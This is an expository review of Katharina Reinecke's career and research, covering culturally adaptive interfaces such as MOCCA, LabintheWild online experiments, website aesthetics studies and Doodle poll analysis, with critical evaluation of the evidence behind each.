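# Katharina Reinecke: career and research, from culturally adaptive interfaces to human-AI interaction

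## Career, collaborators, honors and present role

Katharina Reinecke is a professor of computer science at the University of Washington in Seattle. She works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Most of her work is on whether people's culture affects which technology suits them, and what designers should do about it. Culture here means the values, norms and behaviors that a social group, such as a nation or a community within one, learns and shares. But many studies, including hers, use country as a rough substitute for culture.

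A user interface is the part of a program that a person sees and operates: its buttons and colors, the amount of text on a page, the order in which it takes someone through a task. Software companies that sell abroad usually adjust the interface by localization, which means making a version for one country, and they tend to stop at the language, the date format and the currency. Reinecke studies what they leave alone. Her worry, as she told UW News, the university's news service, in 2025, is that technology will go on working best for people who resemble its developers. Those people are mostly WEIRD: Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. (Researchers use the label for the people they most often study.)

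### An e-learning program in Rwanda

Reinecke came to the subject through a project that went badly at first. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), the German Academic Exchange Service gave her a scholarship in 2005 for a six-month research stay in Rwanda. That year she taught introductory Java programming at the National University of Rwanda in Butare and developed imbuto, an e-learning program for the country's agricultural advisers with information about new ways to make farms more productive. Her diploma thesis at the University of Koblenz in Germany was also about a learning platform for these advisers.

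The earliest detailed account is in a paper Reinecke wrote with Abraham Bernstein, by then her doctoral adviser. *Culturally Adaptive Software* (2007) describes a process that began with interviews and questionnaires in Rwanda about the people who would use the program. After a first version was built, tests with Rwandans alternated with revisions. The tests soon showed that users had trouble both taking in the information and operating the software. Reinecke and Bernstein blamed too much freedom of choice. They wrote that Rwandans learn from an early age to follow instructions strictly, and that the range of functions seemed to overwhelm users. The interface also needed more color, a more realistic appearance, and a playful arrangement that let people explore.

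(It is a little odd that users who had too much freedom also needed room to explore. Perhaps a smaller set of functions made exploring less daunting, but Reinecke and Bernstein do not explain how the two findings fit together.)

After about five months of this, they report, the program was easier to use and people needed less time to get used to it, which they describe as a gain in efficiency. That time went into one program for one group of users, and each further culture would have required more. They judged this "prohibitively expensive" as a general method. They also saw a problem that money alone would not solve. Designers find it hard to recognize their own cultural preferences, and so do not know which parts of a program to change. Imbuto's designer, for example, had gone to the country and asked questions first, but still produced an interface that did not suit its users.

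The episode is weak evidence, though, that cultural adaptation works. Reinecke and Bernstein don't report the number of participants or any measurements. They also don't say whether the same people tested successive versions, and if they did, some of the improvement could have come from practice. No one compared the revised program with one whose design had been improved without regard to culture. The remark about Rwandan upbringing is a generalization about a whole nation, and Reinecke and Bernstein mention in the same paper that critics find such generalizations stereotypical. Imbuto gave them a reason to research the question, and the paper is mostly a plan for that research.

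Reinecke told the story again in the 2025 interview, when UW News asked what had led to her book *Digital Culture Shock*. In this version, she presented the software to some of the advisers, who "very politely" told her that they did not like how it looked and did not find it intuitive. She called it an embarrassment. She had assumed that most people would prefer plain gray and white, and she came to see that her own background had shaped many such small decisions, including whether to guide users through the program or let them explore.

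Of the two accounts, only the interview includes the polite rejection and only the 2007 paper includes the months of repair. The accounts do not conflict, and both mention color and the question of guidance. The 2007 paper is the better source for what the tests found, because the interview was given about twenty years after the events and presents them as the origin of a career. Both accounts come from the developer, and neither includes an adviser's account.

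### From Koblenz to Seattle

Reinecke received her diploma from Koblenz in March 2006 and started at the University of Zurich that May. She earned her doctorate there in May 2010, under Bernstein and Anthony Jameson, with the dissertation *Culturally Adaptive User Interfaces*. To avoid the expense of imbuto, she proposed having software do the adapting, and she built MOCCA, a system that rearranges its own interface to suit a user's cultural background. During the doctorate, in 2009, she returned to Butare to teach software engineering.

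From November 2010 to November 2013, she was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard with the computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos. She and Gajos founded LabintheWild, a website where unpaid volunteers take part in experiments in return for personal feedback. She was an assistant professor at the University of Michigan's School of Information from January 2014 to July 2015. The University of Washington's computer science department, then known as UW CSE, announced her appointment while she was still at Michigan, and she started there as an assistant professor in August 2015.

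The University of Washington promoted Reinecke to associate professor in September 2019. She became a full professor between April 2023, when her curriculum vitae still listed her as an associate professor, and September 2025, when Joseph (2025) called her a professor in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, an article for the university's College of Arts and Sciences.

On her homepage, Reinecke offers a simpler explanation for her interest in culture than the one about Rwanda. She grew up in Germany and has lived in ten cities in five countries on four continents.

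### Collaborators and students

Reinecke did almost all of this research with others. Bernstein was her main co-author on adaptive interfaces. She worked with Gajos on LabintheWild, visual preferences and Hevelius, a system that uses a simple computer mouse task to help physicians assess ataxia (a loss of coordination) and parkinsonism. By 2023, more than 200 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital had tried Hevelius.

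At Washington, Reinecke has worked with Gary Hsieh on communicating science to the public and with Jacob Wobbrock on accessibility. She and René Just developed tools for other researchers, including Tea, a programming language that automates statistical analysis. She and Nigini Oliveira studied how people from different countries take part in question-and-answer sites. Oliveira joined her group as a postdoctoral fellow in 2017 and is now its research scientist.

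In her AI research, Reinecke also works with Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, studying the values and norms in language models, which are AI systems that learn from and produce text. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist who specializes in child development, and the computer scientist Rajesh Rao joined her in trying to teach an AI system altruism from the behavior of people playing a game. Since 2023, Reinecke, Sap and Meltzoff have also shared a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) on the values of conversational AI.

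Her research group is called the Wildlab, and its website lists five former doctoral students.

| Former student | Doctorate | Subject of work with Reinecke | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Thayer | 2020 | How culture affects the way learners use visual debuggers, tools for following what a program does | Faculty, University of Washington Information School |
| Judith Yaaqoubi | 2021 | What practitioners think of adapting web products to culture | Microsoft |
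| Tal August | 2022 | Adapting language to different online audiences | Faculty, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Qisheng Li | 2022 | Online studies with volunteers who have cognitive disabilities | Meta, then Google |
| Spencer Williams | 2023 | Explaining research on COVID-19 vaccines to the public | Faculty, University of Washington Information School |

She supervised some of the five with colleagues. Noah Smith, who works on machine learning and language, co-chaired August's thesis, Sean Munson co-chaired Yaaqoubi's, and Hsieh co-advised Williams. Reinecke lists herself only as a member of Thayer's doctoral committee.

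### Accessibility, science writing and foreseeing harm

Reinecke's group studies how users differ from the people who write their software, including in culture, age, education, language and ability. Much of its work has no particular connection to countries.

One example from accessibility is VoxLens, a 2022 plug-in for web pages that makes online charts accessible to screen-reader users and lets them interact with the data. Blind people often use screen readers, which read a page aloud, but charts are hard to read aloud. The year before, the project's lead author, Ather Sharif, had studied these users' experiences with online charts, together with Reinecke, Wobbrock and Sanjana Chintalapati. Olivia Wang and Alida Muongchan also worked on VoxLens. Sharif, Reinecke and Wobbrock then turned to maps and to making the finer detail in charts accessible.

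August's work with Reinecke applies a similar idea to scientific writing, where the mismatch is between an expert's language and a reader's. In 2020, they published a study with Dallas Card, Hsieh and Smith of how the language of r/science, a Reddit forum, can keep newcomers out. In 2022, August, Reinecke and Smith published a method for generating definitions of scientific terms at an adjustable level of complexity. A 2024 paper they wrote with Kyle Lo examines what goes right and wrong when software generates plain-language summaries for audiences other than a "general" one.

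Reinecke developed BLIP with her doctoral student Rock Yuren Pang, Sebastin Santy and Just to help people think about the harm a technology might do. The system extracts and summarizes undesirable consequences described in online articles and sorts them into categories. Users can then browse and comment. Because it relies on articles, BLIP can supply precedents but can't help with harms nobody has written about. The project is part of a longer effort by Reinecke, who held an NSF grant on unintended consequences from 2020 and taught computer ethics from 2021. In a 2023 white paper, she, Pang, Dan Grossman and Tadayoshi Kohno argued for considering such consequences early, often and in every part of computer science.

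### Honors, conferences and a startup

In 2008, the Hasler Foundation gave Reinecke its Swiss Computer Science Challenge Award and began to fund research she had proposed with Bernstein. She received the Mercator Prize from the Mercator Foundation in 2011 and the Madrona Prize from the investment firm Madrona Venture Group in 2017. Her curriculum vitae lists who gave these three prizes but not the work that earned them. Her NSF CAREER award, which ran from 2016 to 2022, is a research grant for designing interfaces for culturally diverse groups based on data, according to its title.

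The paper awards say more about the research, and she shares them with her co-authors. Two went to work with Bernstein on interfaces that adapt to culture: a best-paper award in 2009 at a conference on user modeling, and the European Research Paper of the Year award in 2014. At CHI, a leading conference in HCI, she has been on three winning teams:

- In 2013, with David Flatla, Carl Gutwin and Gajos, for SPRWeb, a system that recolors websites so that people can tell the colors apart while the page keeps its emotional effect.
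- In 2016, with Flatla and Christopher Brooks, for a way to show designers which colors their users cannot distinguish.
- In 2017, with Yea-Seul Kim and Jessica Hullman, for the finding that people remember and understand data better after seeing their own predictions alongside it.

Reinecke was first author only on the 2016 paper. Li led another prizewinning paper, a 2021 study of what online tests mean to people with cognitive and mental disabilities. A paper led by Santy and Jenny Liang, on bias in language datasets and models, won an outstanding-paper award in 2023. Reinecke's latest honor is a 2026 Nautilus Book Award, evidently for *Digital Culture Shock* (Princeton University Press, 2025).

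She has also helped run two Association for Computing Machinery conferences. She and Michael Bernstein (not her Zurich adviser) were program co-chairs of UIST, on user interface software, in 2019. For CSCW 2022, on computer-supported cooperative work, she and three colleagues oversaw the selection of papers, a job that lasted two years.

Outside the university, Reinecke co-founded Augury Design, a startup that predicts how well a website's design will do. It grew out of a research system of the same name and bases its predictions on LabintheWild data, so it makes commercial use of answers from unpaid volunteers.

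### Present role

Reinecke is associate director of research and communication at the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering, as Washington's computer science department is now called. She held that post by September 2025 and still listed it on her homepage in 2026. According to UW College of Engineering's *Dan Grossman appointed interim Allen School director* (2026), Grossman, her co-author on the white paper, later replaced Magda Balazinska as director, on August 17, 2026. The announcement covered only the directorship. A month later, White (2026) interviewed Reinecke and Smith for *Professors Katharina Reinecke, Noah A. Smith on transparent and beneficial AI*, the first article in a series on the school's "grand challenges", problems its researchers had chosen over the previous year. Reinecke and Smith's challenge is how to make AI transparent and equally useful to everyone.

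She runs the Wildlab, which had seven doctoral students in 2026 and was not accepting new ones for the coming academic year. She also directs the Center for Globally Beneficial AI, or Globe.AI, which Joseph described as newly launched in September 2025. Meltzoff and Kurtis Heimerl, an associate professor in the Allen School, were its associate directors at the launch. Heimerl and Reinecke had earlier shared a grant on how rural and urban Americans see internet technology.

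Globe.AI brings together faculty, students and postdoctoral researchers from across the university and people from Seattle's technology companies. Its mission is to create AI that is fair and responsive to cultures and communities around the world. Its projects range from teaching AI systems cultural values to studying how caste prejudice appears in conversations that language models write. The members want AI to adapt to people's norms, languages and ways of communicating without harming them or their communities, and they consider how far AI should adapt an open question.

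## Doctoral work at Zurich: culturally adaptive interfaces and their controlled tests

Work on imbuto had shown that designing for one culture at a time was expensive. In her Zurich dissertation, *Culturally Adaptive User Interfaces*, Reinecke (2010) pointed out a second problem with localization, which is that it gives everyone in a country the same interface even though many people have lived in several countries. An Indian who has spent years in Belgium has to use either the Indian or the Belgian version of a website, though a mixture might suit her better.

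Reinecke's alternative was an interface that adapts itself, an approach she called cultural adaptivity. She predicted that people would work faster and be happier with such an interface than with one that never changes, and that the method would take a fraction of the time localization does. She also expected the interface to suit people from the first screen. Adaptive software usually has to observe its users for a while before it has useful information about them, and by then a visitor who dislikes a website may have left.

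### How MOCCA builds an interface

She tested the idea with MOCCA, which is a to-do list on the web. Users write the content of a to-do list themselves, so there were no articles or pictures in it that might appeal to one culture more than another. Reinecke designed ten parts of the interface in three versions each. That makes 30 pieces of design work, which combine into 118,098 different interfaces if one counts layouts for left-to-right and right-to-left readers. (This is her case for the saving in time. She relied on having built MOCCA, not on a comparison of how long the two methods take.)

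A new user answers three questions: where do you live now, where else have you lived, and for how long in each place? MOCCA then works out how much each country counts:

influence of a country = months lived there ÷ age in months

The next step needs numbers for the countries themselves, and Reinecke took them from Geert Hofstede. He had compared IBM employees in 40 countries between 1967 and 1973, and he later extended the comparison to 74 countries and regions. Each country has a score on up to five cultural dimensions. MOCCA multiplies a country's score by its influence on the user and adds up the results:

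user's score = sum of (country's score × country's influence)

It does this separately for each dimension, then compares the result with the world average. A score within ten points of the average counts as medium, and anything outside that range as low or high. Each label selects a version of some part of the interface. In 2013, Reinecke and Bernstein, in *Knowing What a User Likes*, gave rules for all three levels, of which these are the extremes:

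| Dimension | Meaning of a high score | Interface for a low score | Interface for a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People accept hierarchy and inequality | Menu with nested levels, plain list of to-dos, few visible divisions | Flat menu, to-dos shown as icons, borders around each area |
| Individualism | People see themselves as independent of groups | Many colors | A uniform color scheme |
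| Masculinity | Competition matters more than consensus and care for the weak | Pastel colors | Bright colors with strong contrast |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People dislike ambiguous and unstructured situations | Short tips; everything stays available while a dialog is open | Permanent step-by-step helper; a dialog hides everything else |
| Long-term orientation | People save and work toward distant goals | Few details until the user clicks | All details at once, with large icons |

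A 30-year-old who has lived in Malaysia for 240 months and in Germany for 120 would have a power distance score of 81, because Malaysia scores 104, Germany scores 35, and 2/3 × 104 + 1/3 × 35 = 81. That is high compared with the world average of 61 given in the dissertation, so this user would get a flat menu, icons and clear borders. The same weighting gives 40 for individualism and 55 for masculinity, both medium, and 46 for uncertainty avoidance, which is low. The colors would therefore be moderate in number and strength, and help would appear as short tips. The dissertation lists no long-term orientation score for Malaysia, so someone would have to substitute a similar country's score before MOCCA could set the level of detail. Reinecke and Bernstein did this for Switzerland, using Germany's score.

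The rules came from earlier studies of how websites differ between countries, and deriving them took a good deal of judgment. For example, in her summary of those studies, Reinecke recommends strong help for people with a high power distance score, but in MOCCA only uncertainty avoidance determines how much help people get, which is why the person in the example gets so little. Some rules also changed between publications. In *Improving Performance, Perceived Usability, and Aesthetics with Culturally Adaptive User Interfaces* (2011), Reinecke and Bernstein had used individualism to determine how strongly MOCCA separates the areas of the screen. Under that rule, the same person would get a medium amount of structure instead of the maximum.

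The formula also gives a month in infancy the same weight as a month at age 30. Reinecke and Bernstein thought school years might well matter more, but they had no good basis for choosing other weights. They tried several variants and kept the one that best matched people's preferences. Adding the parents' nationality, which they had expected to help, made the predictions worse in a later test.

MOCCA can also revise its rules. Users can change any part of the interface in an editor. MOCCA groups people whose five scores are similar and estimates whether someone would like an element by averaging the choices of others in the group, giving more weight to those with the closest scores. Deliberate choices count for more than settings people left alone. New users receive the revised interface, while existing users see a suggestion that they can ignore.

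A separate component tracks mouse movements for signs that a user is struggling, such as long hovering, and offers more help. Reinecke tried it on only eight people. They clicked faster in their second task, as she expected of more experienced users, but unexpectedly moved the mouse faster in their first.

### Predicting what people would choose

Reinecke first checked the rules with an online survey about interface and learning preferences. It had 45 questions, each with a five-point scale, and drew 30 usable responses. The rules' predictions were off by 1.08 points on average, which she considered fairly good. But always guessing the middle of the scale would be off by only 1.2 points on average if the answers were spread evenly, and by less if they clustered near the middle. The survey therefore provides little support for the rules.

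Reinecke and Bernstein followed with a better test in 2009, in *Tell Me Where You've Lived, and I'll Tell You What You Like*, the paper that won the user-modeling award. They asked 30 people at a university in Zurich, most of whom had lived in at least two countries, to assemble their own to-do list from paper parts. Participants chose one of three versions of each of eight features, and Reinecke and Bernstein compared the choices with the interface MOCCA would have generated. They dropped one feature from the analysis because participants found one of its versions confusing. For the other seven, MOCCA predicted 61% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

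Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because choices were spread evenly over the three versions in the study as a whole but not for every feature. Twenty of the 30 participants chose the medium version of the help function, so offering it to everyone would have been right 67% of the time, while MOCCA was right 50% of the time. All five participants it expected to want the step-by-step helper turned it down. It did far better on the amount of information shown, with 90% correct. When Reinecke and Bernstein predicted three of the features from a different Hofstede dimension, accuracy fell, which suggests that the original links between dimensions and features contributed to MOCCA's accuracy, at least for these participants.

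The 2013 paper covers the same 30 people and adds 75 students who had lived in only one country. The students came from one university each in Thailand, Switzerland and Rwanda. They also chose among paper parts, this time for all eight features.

| Group | Participants | Choices predicted by the original rules | Choices predicted by the revised rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly lived in several countries | 30 | 61.0% | Not tested |
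| Thailand | 30 | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Switzerland | 24 | 56.8% | 60.4% |
| Rwanda | 21 | 24.4% | 54.2% |

The average for the four groups under the original rules is 51%, compared with 33% by chance. That average includes Rwanda, the country that had inspired Reinecke's idea, where the rules did worse than guessing. Reinecke and Bernstein suggested two reasons. Hofstede had scored East Africa as a region but not Rwanda itself, and the studies behind the rules had mostly compared Europeans, Americans and Asians.

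The improvement in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because Reinecke and Bernstein tested the revised rules on the same people whose choices they had used to revise them. They had replaced a prediction with a country's most popular choice whenever a significant majority had made that choice. MOCCA gives everyone who has lived in only one country the same interface, so switching to that group's most popular choice cannot lower MOCCA's score. Even with this advantage, the revised rules missed between 34% and 46% of the choices, so students at the same university still disagreed a good deal. A fair test of the revised rules would need new participants.

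In each country, a significant majority chose the same version of at least six of the eight features. This supports the idea that people from one country share some preferences, but it doesn't show that Hofstede's dimensions explain them. Thailand and Rwanda have similar scores on most dimensions, but their students chose differently on five features. MOCCA predicted that both groups would like many colors. Of the 30 Thai students, 26 chose the most colorful version, but only two of the 21 Rwandans did, and ten chose the plainest.

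That is also the opposite of what Reinecke had learned from imbuto, whose Rwandan users wanted more color. Being Rwandan did not by itself predict how much color someone wanted. Perhaps students and agricultural advisers have different tastes, or perhaps people want different things from a to-do list than from a course on farming.

The differences between the three groups may not all have been cultural. Women made up 70% of the Thai group, a third of the Swiss and a fifth of the Rwandan, and the Thai students were about five years younger on average. Reinecke and Bernstein controlled for education and computer skills, but the groups were too small to separate the effects of nationality from those of gender and age.

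### Working with an adapted interface

People may choose an interface that does not help them work, so in the 2011 experiment Reinecke and Bernstein had 41 people use MOCCA on a computer. The participants, all students or graduates living in Switzerland, represented 25 nationalities. Each used two versions, one generated from their own history of residence and one for someone who had lived only in the United States. Reinecke and Bernstein chose the US version as the standard because American companies make so much of the world's software.

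With each version, participants created a category and a project, added a to-do, and looked up another to-do's due date. These tasks built on one another and always came in the same order. The order of the two versions varied between participants so that practice would not favor either. Both versions were in English, and the experimenter logged in for the participants to conceal which version was theirs. This makes it unlikely that people did better just because they knew the software was tailored to them. Reinecke and Bernstein also switched off MOCCA's learning features, so the results concern only its initial guess from the three questions.

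On average, people finished the three tasks in 215 seconds with the adapted version and 276 with the US version, or 22% less time. They needed about 24 clicks instead of 31 and made 0.7 errors instead of 2.4. They also rated the adapted version as easier to use. Overall, 66% preferred the adapted version, 29% preferred the US version, and the rest were neutral.

These are large differences for software with so little information about its users. But the match with their culture may not have caused them, because the two versions also differed in ways that could matter to anyone. In the US version, people had to open a category before they could see its projects, which took extra clicks. That version was also nearly monochrome, because the United States has the highest individualism score of any country in Hofstede's comparison. Most participants received a more colorful adapted version, and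 color was what they praised most often about it. A colorful to-do list with a flat menu might be better whatever the user's culture.

Reinecke and Bernstein acknowledged that participants might have been just as pleased with an interface adapted for somebody else. They never gave anyone such an interface, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of culture from that of a different design. It does show that these participants did better with the versions MOCCA made for them than with its US version.

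The paper has some indirect evidence on whether cultural fit was responsible for the preference. If it was, people from Western countries should have had less reason to reject the US version. Among the 22 participants who had spent most of their lives in the West, 68% preferred the adapted version, compared with 74% of the 19 from Asia and Latin America. Reinecke and Bernstein took this as support for their view, but in groups of this size the gap amounts to about one person.

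It is also unclear whether the advantage would last. Each session took an hour at most, and Reinecke and Bernstein expected the difference in speed to shrink as people got used to the software. They also argued that the adapted version would beat ordinary localization, which would have shown these participants MOCCA's Swiss version, because that version looks much like the US one. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

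### The objection to Hofstede's scores

All of this work depends on Hofstede's model, which describes a national culture with five numbers. Brendan McSweeney criticized the model in 2002, and Reinecke and Bernstein cite him in each of the three papers. As they summarize the criticism, Hofstede reduces culture to nationality and ignores how values change. His data also came from employees of a single company, who may not resemble their compatriots.

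Reinecke and Bernstein replied that no other classification had both scores for countries and research linking those scores to interface preferences. With Hofstede's scores, they could also make predictions for countries that interface researchers had never studied. They designed MOCCA so that another model of culture could replace his, and they argued that weighting the countries where a person has lived treats that person as more than a citizen of one nation.

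This last argument works for people who have moved. Someone who has lived only in Thailand still gets exactly the Thai scores, and so the same initial interface as everyone else who has lived only there. Reinecke had criticized localization for the same thing. MOCCA lets users add their religion or education and change the interface by hand, but few people fill in long questionnaires, which is why she had limited the initial questions to three. The rest of the reply explains why Hofstede's scores were convenient. Their validity depends on how well they predicted, which was respectable in Thailand and Switzerland but poor in Rwanda.

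In her dissertation, Reinecke recalls many discussions about Hofstede with the cultural anthropologists who had worked with her on the list of influences that MOCCA can store. She writes that neither she nor they were convinced that his dimensions apply generally. She thought the dimensions predicted preferences well enough to be useful, but wanted someone to compare them with other models. She also called for studies with more countries, and with people who were not all highly educated and good with computers. For such studies, she would need far more participants than she could recruit at a few universities.

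## Online experiments and usage records at Harvard, Michigan and Washington

Reinecke and Bernstein's largest test of MOCCA's rules, with 105 participants, was too small to separate the influence of nationality from that of age or gender. Comparing 40 countries, two genders and five age groups gives 400 combinations, so 8,000 participants are needed to have just 20 people in each.

Laboratories also tend to recruit students from Western, industrialized countries. In *LabintheWild* (2015), Reinecke and Gajos cite an estimate that 95% of findings in psychology and related fields come from such samples. Researchers can pay a wider range of people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, but 81% of its workers came from India and the United States, and some rushed through tasks to earn more.

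HCI research also relies heavily on Western participants. In *How WEIRD is CHI?* (2021), Sebastian Linxen, Reinecke and four colleagues examined where participants came from in papers published at the CHI conference between 2016 and 2020. Western samples accounted for 73% of the findings, although Western countries have less than 12% of the world's population. Counting by country may understate how narrow the samples are, because a sample from India can also consist of computer science students.

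### How LabintheWild works

Reinecke and Gajos launched LabintheWild in July 2012 with three experiments, which they advertised on their own social networks. Anyone can take part without an account. Each experiment lasts 5 to 15 minutes and ends by showing participants how their results compare with other people's.

The reward does not have to match the research question. One experiment measured how people of different ages move a mouse, which meant clicking on dots for about five minutes. Few people would do that for fun, so Reinecke and Gajos had the software guess each participant's age from the mouse movements and advertised the experiment as "Can we guess your age?" (The consent form explained the real purpose.)

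Participants then do most of the recruiting. Every experiment has share buttons, and the results page suggests two more experiments. By 2014, visitors were coming from more than 5,000 websites, and over a quarter of all visits came from Facebook.

Between July 2012 and April 2014, visitors to LabintheWild completed 744,739 sessions in 11 experiments. The age-guessing experiment accounted for about three quarters of them. The total counts sessions rather than people because LabintheWild does not track participants from one experiment to the next. In *Volunteer-Based Online Studies With Older Adults and People with Disabilities* (2018), Li, Gajos and Reinecke analyzed four experiments with 355,656 participants.

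Without accounts, researchers cannot follow people over time and have to ask participants whether they have taken a test before. Experiments that depend on deception are also risky, because participants may tell their friends about the trick.

### Checks against laboratory results

The volunteers are unsupervised, and one reported that a cat had sat on the keyboard. Reinecke and Gajos repeated three laboratory experiments online to find out how much the lack of supervision matters.

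One experiment tested whether people give considered opinions. In 2006, Lindgaard and colleagues had shown 20 people a set of websites for half a second each, asked them to rate the visual appeal, and then repeated the whole set. Each person's two sets of ratings correlated above 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On LabintheWild, 92% of 10,735 North American volunteers reached that level. Among the 199 aged 18 to 24, probably the closest in age to the laboratory group, 86% had correlations above 0.8, compared with 75% in the laboratory.

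In another experiment, which required effort, participants memorized one to six symbols and said whether a symbol shown afterward was among them. In the laboratory, each additional symbol adds about the same amount of time to the response. The volunteers showed the same pattern, taking 52 milliseconds longer per symbol, with average times that fell almost exactly on a straight line. Reinecke and Gajos had first removed 8% of the sessions for low accuracy and 15% of the blocks of trials for signs of distraction, but the original laboratory study had also excluded three of its 11 participants. Even without the accuracy cutoff, volunteers were right 95% of the time with six symbols, compared with 90% in an earlier laboratory study.

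In the last experiment, participants looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose the word that best described each expression. Reinecke and Gajos compared British volunteers with British laboratory participants of similar ages, separately for men and women. None of the four differences in average score was statistically significant.

That does not show the groups were equal, though. In the general population, men and women on LabintheWild each scored 1.2 points higher than those in the laboratory. Both differences would have been significant without the correction Reinecke and Gajos made for running several tests. Perhaps people who take a "social intelligence" test for fun tend to do well on it.

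The experiments are good evidence that unpaid volunteers pay attention, but they don't establish whether a test measures the same thing in every country. When Reinecke and Gajos compared native English speakers from ten countries on the eyes test, volunteers from India and Malaysia scored significantly lower than those from six of the other countries. The researchers thought people might be better at reading familiar kinds of faces and expressions, and cautioned against using the test to compare very different cultures.

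Huber and Gajos later reproduced two more laboratory findings with unpaid volunteers, this time in virtual environments. The results held on desktop computers, phones and virtual reality headsets.

### First impressions of websites

Reinecke had based MOCCA's rules on other people's studies, but with LabintheWild she could ask users directly. In *Predicting Users' First Impressions of Website Aesthetics*, Reinecke, Yeh and colleagues (2013) tried to calculate from a screenshot how much people would like a page at first sight. They chose 450 little-known websites and showed each for half a second, too briefly for anyone to take in much of the content. On nine-point scales, 184 volunteers rated how colorful the pages were, 122 rated how complex they were, and 242 rated their visual appeal.

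The team then wrote software to measure features of the screenshots, such as how saturated the colors are and how many separate areas of text and images there are. A combination of such measurements accounted for 78% of the variation in websites' average colorfulness ratings and 65% for complexity. Using these two scores and people's age, gender and education, Reinecke and colleagues built a model that accounted for 48% of the variation in appeal. Complexity mattered more than color, and people particularly disliked very complex pages.

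A sample of 242 was too small to compare countries. For *Quantifying Visual Preferences Around the World* (2014), Reinecke and Gajos had 39,975 volunteers from 179 countries rate websites from a set of 430. Each volunteer rated 30 websites twice, which produced about 2.4 million ratings. Reinecke and Gajos analyzed the ratings of 32,222 volunteers, excluding the rest for reasons such as poor eyesight or implausible answers about their background.

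On average, people liked moderately complex pages best. Reinecke and Gajos expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings spread. Pages near the ideal complexity scored 2.0 standard deviations higher than the most complex 5% and 0.6 higher than the simplest 5%. For colorfulness, the corresponding differences were 0.8 and 0.3. The ideal levels varied between groups:

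| Group | Preferred colorfulness (scale 1–9) | Preferred complexity (scale 1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Men | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Women | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Aged 31–40 | 5.6 | 4.1–4.2 |
| Over 50 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Less than high school | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Doctorate | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Preferences differed more between countries. Preferred colorfulness was between 3.6 and 4.4 in Finland, Russia, France and Germany, 6.1 in the United States, and 7.6 in Macedonia (now North Macedonia). Preferred complexity was lowest in Russia, at 2.5, and between 4.6 and 4.8 in Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Mexico and Chile. Neighboring countries often had similar preferences, which Reinecke and Gajos attribute to migration and other cultural exchange.

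American volunteers liked an average amount of color, but MOCCA's US version was nearly monochrome. Although MOCCA is a to-do list rather than a website, and Americans made up a large part of the average, this suggests that the adapted version did better in the MOCCA experiment partly because it was compared with a US version that many Americans would not have liked either.

Reinecke and Gajos write that their model explains 47% of the variance in first impressions. But most of that comes from terms for the individual website and the individual participant, which reflect that some pages are more popular than others and some people give higher marks. Colorfulness, complexity and all the demographic information together account for only 7%. The 2013 model had similar terms, so its 48% probably comes largely from them as well. A person's country, age and education therefore do little to predict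 how that person will rate a particular page, although a small average difference may still matter to a company with millions of visitors.

The two studies also disagree about age. In the 2013 study, participants over 45 liked simple pages more than other age groups did, but in the 2014 study, older participants preferred more complex ones. Reinecke and Gajos attributed the difference to a more varied and, on average, less educated sample in 2014. That explanation is hard to judge because their education figures differ for what must be largely the same group. They reported that 41% of the volunteers had at least some college education, but in their 2015 paper they reported that 73.5% were in college or had a degree. The much larger size of the 2014 sample is a better reason to trust its result.

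In *The Influence of User Interface Attributes on Aesthetics*, Christian Wolff and others at the University of Regensburg found a similar general pattern. Complexity was the strongest predictor of appeal, and more complex interfaces appealed less. People preferred medium or moderately high colorfulness.

### Scheduling polls

Reinecke turned to records from Doodle, a Swiss service for finding a meeting time, to study what people do, since ratings of screenshots only measure what they say they like. In a Doodle poll, one person lists several possible times, and the others mark the ones that suit them. Participants can see each other's answers in an open poll but not in a hidden one.

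In *Doodle Around the World* (2013), Reinecke, Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 1,536,022 anonymous polls from 211 countries, using internet addresses to determine the country. They compared national averages with Hofstede's individualism scores. In the table, a value of 1 would mean that countries rank in the same order on both measures, −1 that the order is reversed, and 0 that there is no relationship.

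| Measure | Countries | Correlation with individualism |
|---|---|---|
| Polls per internet user | 76 | 0.65 |
| Time from creating a poll to the first proposed date | 47 | 0.60 |
| Time participants took to respond | 47 | 0.50 |
| Share of proposed times that suited everyone (open polls) | 52 | −0.32 |
| Share of proposed times that participants accepted (open polls) | 52 | 0.62 |

People in collectivist countries, where group ties count for more, accepted fewer of the proposed times but agreed more often. Reinecke and colleagues had expected them to accept more times in order to be agreeable. They concluded that these people were concentrating on times that others had already chosen. Indian polls had the most agreement, with 28% of the times suiting everyone, compared with 15% in the United States.

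The overall difference between open and hidden polls supports this explanation. On average, 20% of the times in an open poll suited everyone, compared with 11% in a hidden one. However, organizers chose which polls to hide, and they may have used hidden polls for different kinds of meetings than open ones. Smaller groups also agree more easily, and the team does not report adjusting the agreement figures for the number of participants.

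The correlations also do not show that individualism caused the differences. Use of Doodle also rose with national income (a correlation of 0.57), and Reinecke and colleagues note that richer countries have more office work and so more meetings to schedule. They did not know what the polls were for and acknowledge that differences in employment might explain the results. Some countries did not fit the pattern. Americans planned only 17 days ahead, about as far as people in Thailand and China, while Mexicans planned 28 days ahead.

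The comparison also had less data than the total of 1.5 million polls suggests. About 89% of the polls came from the United States, Germany and Switzerland, but each country counts as one point in a correlation. A country needed only a little over 100 polls to be included in the comparisons of agreement, and as few as five of those could be hidden.

### Online courses

In *Demographic Differences in How Students Navigate Through MOOCs* (2014), Guo and Reinecke analyzed the records of 140,546 students in four massive open online courses (MOOCs) on the platform edX in fall 2012. Instead of Hofstede's scores, they used a more specific measure of students' background, the number of pupils per teacher in each country's primary schools. They expected students from large classes to be more used to following a teacher, and so to go through a course in the order given.

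Most of the analysis covers the 14,645 students who earned a certificate, because many others may never have intended to finish. On average, these students never opened 22% of the course pages. They went back to an earlier page about once for every page they visited, most often from an assignment or exam to a lecture, probably to look up an answer.

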